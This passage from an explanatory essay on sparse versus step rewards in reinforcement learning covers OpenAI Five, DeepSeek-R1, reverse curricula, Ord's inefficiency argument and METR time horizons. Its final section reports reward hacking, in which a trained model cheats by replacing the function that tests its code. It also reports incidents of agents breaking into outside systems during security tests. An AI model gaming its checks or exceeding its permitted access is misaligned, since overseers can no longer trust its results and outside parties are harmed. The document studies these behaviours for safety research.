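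The step rewards mattered partly because of discounting. Berner and colleagues calculated the agent's time horizon by dividing the length of a step, 0.133 seconds, by 1 − γ. One of their trained agents had a horizon of 180 seconds (γ ≈ 0.9993), so a reward of 1 at the end of a 45-minute game was worth about 0.0000003 at the start. With a 12-minute horizon, the same reward is worth about 0.02. When they continued training this agent with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more often than before, although the gains became smaller at the longest horizons. They also adjusted the horizon during the main training run. A longer horizon is more useful for a skilled agent, because its later play is good enough for early decisions to affect the result predictably.

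#### The win-only test

In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent rewarded only for the result of the game, and raised the discounting time to an hour. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a rating of 155, compared with 100 for that program, on a scale where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. But it needed far more games than an agent with step rewards. It seemed weaker early in the game and better at coordinating fights near the end, as one would expect if credit reached the late actions first.

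This experiment shows that equally skilled opponents can make a win-only reward usable even over thousands of steps. It doesn't show that such an agent could have beaten the world champions. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the step rewards, because the two agents had different discount factors as well.

#### Learning before the game ends

Training games could last up to two hours, and early in the project the system collected whole games before learning from them. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the agent learned from 256-step segments, about 34 seconds of play, and used its value estimates for the rest of the game. In a smaller experiment, even data about eight versions out of date, or a few minutes in a training run of months, slowed learning significantly.

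An algorithm can learn from an unfinished attempt even when the only reward comes at the end, but it then relies on its own predictions of the result, which can be wrong. If a task takes days, the algorithm must either rely on such predictions or learn from attempts by a much older version of the agent.

### DeepSeek-R1: a model that already succeeds sometimes

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero directly from its pretrained language model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, the rewards came from simple rules that checked whether an answer was right or a program worked, and whether the response had the required format.

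Pretraining made these rewards usable. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, so the model could learn only from problems it solved in some attempts but not in others. A model that picked tokens at random would practically never write a correct solution. Pretrained models write correct solutions much more often, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did in the PURE experiments even before reinforcement learning.

A solution's 12,000 tokens and a game's 20,000 actions aren't comparable measures of difficulty, because a pretrained model needs to learn much less than a new Dota player does. Many tokens in a solution follow almost automatically from the text before them, and many others could change without affecting the answer.

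*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports that R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages, faults that its rewards didn't discourage. To build R1, DeepSeek first trained the pretrained model on thousands of examples of more readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an additional reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on more examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning, partly with rewards from neural networks trained on preferences, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. R1 is evidence that training on final results can improve reasoning, but DeepSeek also needed examples and other rewards to produce the finished model.

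### Other ways to reach a first success

A *reverse curriculum* keeps the single reward at the end of the task but starts the agent near that end, then moves the starting point back as the agent improves. On the ten-step chain, a coin-flipping agent first starts at the tenth step, where one right choice earns the reward of 1. This takes two attempts on average. If the agent always makes that choice correctly from then on, it has only one unfamiliar choice to get right when it starts from the ninth step, which also takes two attempts on average. Working back to the first step takes about 20 attempts, compared with about 1,000 for a first success without the curriculum.

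A real agent is unlikely to learn a choice perfectly from one success. If it gets each practised choice right 90% of the time, it needs about 34 attempts in total to succeed once from every starting point on a ten-step task, and about 3,500 on a fifty-step task. At 99%, the fifty-step task takes about 130 attempts, plus the practice needed to become that reliable. A reverse curriculum makes the first success much easier to find, but the agent still has to master the later steps before its starting point moves back.

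The designer must also be able to start the agent near success. This is easy in a video game with saved positions, and a programming task can start from a nearly finished repair. For a project that takes a month, somebody would have to do most of the work first. Choosing useful starting points requires knowledge of the task, as choosing a potential function does. But a poor choice mainly wastes attempts, because the reward still depends only on the final result.

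Demonstrations give the agent examples of success to copy. If copying raises an agent's accuracy from 50% to 90% per step, its success rate on the ten-step chain rises from 0.1% to 35%, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, combined human games with self-play. DeepSeek's readable examples are also demonstrations, and all the human text in pretraining is too, in a loose sense. A reverse curriculum can also take its starting points from a recorded demonstration, beginning with the last few states.

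An exploration bonus, such as the curiosity bonus used in Montezuma's Revenge, would reward the agent on the chain whenever it got further than before, even if it didn't reach the end. But this bonus is itself a step reward, so it has the risks described earlier.

### The cost of one verdict per attempt

Even when a model succeeds often enough to learn, it may have to write a lot of text before each reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a language model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

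In pretraining, the model predicts each token of an existing text and then learns the right one, which provides at most about 16 bits per token with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Ord puts it at about 3 bits for most of training, because the model can already predict much of the text. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model receives at most one bit for a whole attempt. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token. The 3 bits from pretraining are 30,000 and 3 million times these two figures, so the published range is only a rough guide.

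These figures are upper limits on how much information the model receives, and Ord warns that they don't measure how much it learns or how useful that is. The exact wording of a hasty internet comment may contain many bits that no user will ever need, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games, with three possible results each, provided at most about 70 million bits, or less than 9 megabytes. Combined with the rules and a lot of search, that was enough for AlphaZero to reach superhuman strength.

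Ord suggests the main drawback may be narrower learning. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, while reinforcement learning can make a model extremely good at the tasks its developers selected without improving it much elsewhere. Partial scores could provide more than one bit of information per attempt, but Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

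#### Whether the returns also diminish faster

Ord's later paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares the benefits of using more computation for training and for answering questions. In OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised accuracy on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord argues that reinforcement learning was cost-effective only because it started as a tiny share of the total training cost, and further large increases will soon be unaffordable.

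Ord connects these poor returns with the lack of information per attempt. This can explain why returns diminish faster than in pretraining only if the resulting disadvantage grows during training. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining to reach the same performance, a tenfold increase in computation would still bring the same improvement with either method.

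Longer attempts could increase the computation that reinforcement learning needs for a given improvement. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps so far, total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. If performance also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, a given proportional increase in computation brings half the improvement it would if attempts stayed the same length. Reinforcement learning would then need a 10,000-fold increase in computation to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining computation. Ord's rough estimate is 1,000,000-fold, so longer attempts might explain part of the gap but not all.

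#### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but finds the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. The slopes come from few data points, and better algorithms can change them. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved method gained more than twice as much accuracy as GRPO for the same increase in computation. OpenAI also had little reason to make early reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the total cost.

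Epoch AI's other objection concerns the cost of using the models. In April 2025, one model used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, another model reached that score with about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It cautions that the trend may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real work.

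Cheaper models should make training cheaper too, since an attempt consists mostly of the model writing text. But the verdict still provides at most one bit of information per attempt, even if developers spend the savings on training with tasks ten times as long.

### What progress on longer tasks can show

Measurements so far don't show the slowdown in progress on long tasks that we might expect if a single verdict per attempt were a severe bottleneck. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in METR's earlier estimate for 2019–2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*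 (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Chen and colleagues add that researchers disagree about whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether results on test tasks carry over to messier real work.

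The trend also doesn't show which training method produced the gains. Developers change the pretraining, the rewards and the amount of text a model may write from one generation to the next, and they publish little about how they train their best models. Chen and colleagues note that the same model can complete longer tasks with better software for memory, tools and recovery from mistakes. Reinforcement learning on final results may have caused much of the progress, but so may feedback on single steps. Separating their effects would require training the same model both ways, with equal computation and the same software, and testing it on tasks of different lengths.

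### Whether a final reward is safer

Rewarding only the result doesn't make the final check harder to fool, and the MONA paper argues that it can reinforce a multi-step plan in which earlier steps make the check easier to fool. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents broke into outside systems during security tests, but the public reports don't identify a reward design that would explain them, so a controlled comparison is more informative.

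In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit on programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using GRPO for 400 steps, with ten runs per setting. The model could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it got 3 points if its program passed every test and none if the program was only partly correct. Under partial credit, it got a share of the points for the tests its program passed.

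With partial credit, cheating became dominant slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The cheat first appeared at about the same time with and without partial credit, and eventually became about equally common. Partial credit led to slightly better programs at the end of training.

Partial credit probably caused the small delay by making the first cheats stand out less. Suppose one of 16 attempts cheats and gets 3 points. If the other 15 get nothing, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of 3.87. If five of the others get 0 points, five get 1 and five get 2, the advantage falls to 2.02. The cheat still has the highest reward in the group, so training makes it more likely. Wong and colleagues did find a lower average advantage for the first 50 cheats under partial credit.

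Ten runs could be too few to detect a modest difference, so this result doesn't show that the two rewards are equally safe. Both rewards also score the finished program. A model that scored each line or decision might have detected the tampering before the tests ran, or might have given the model being trained something else to exploit.
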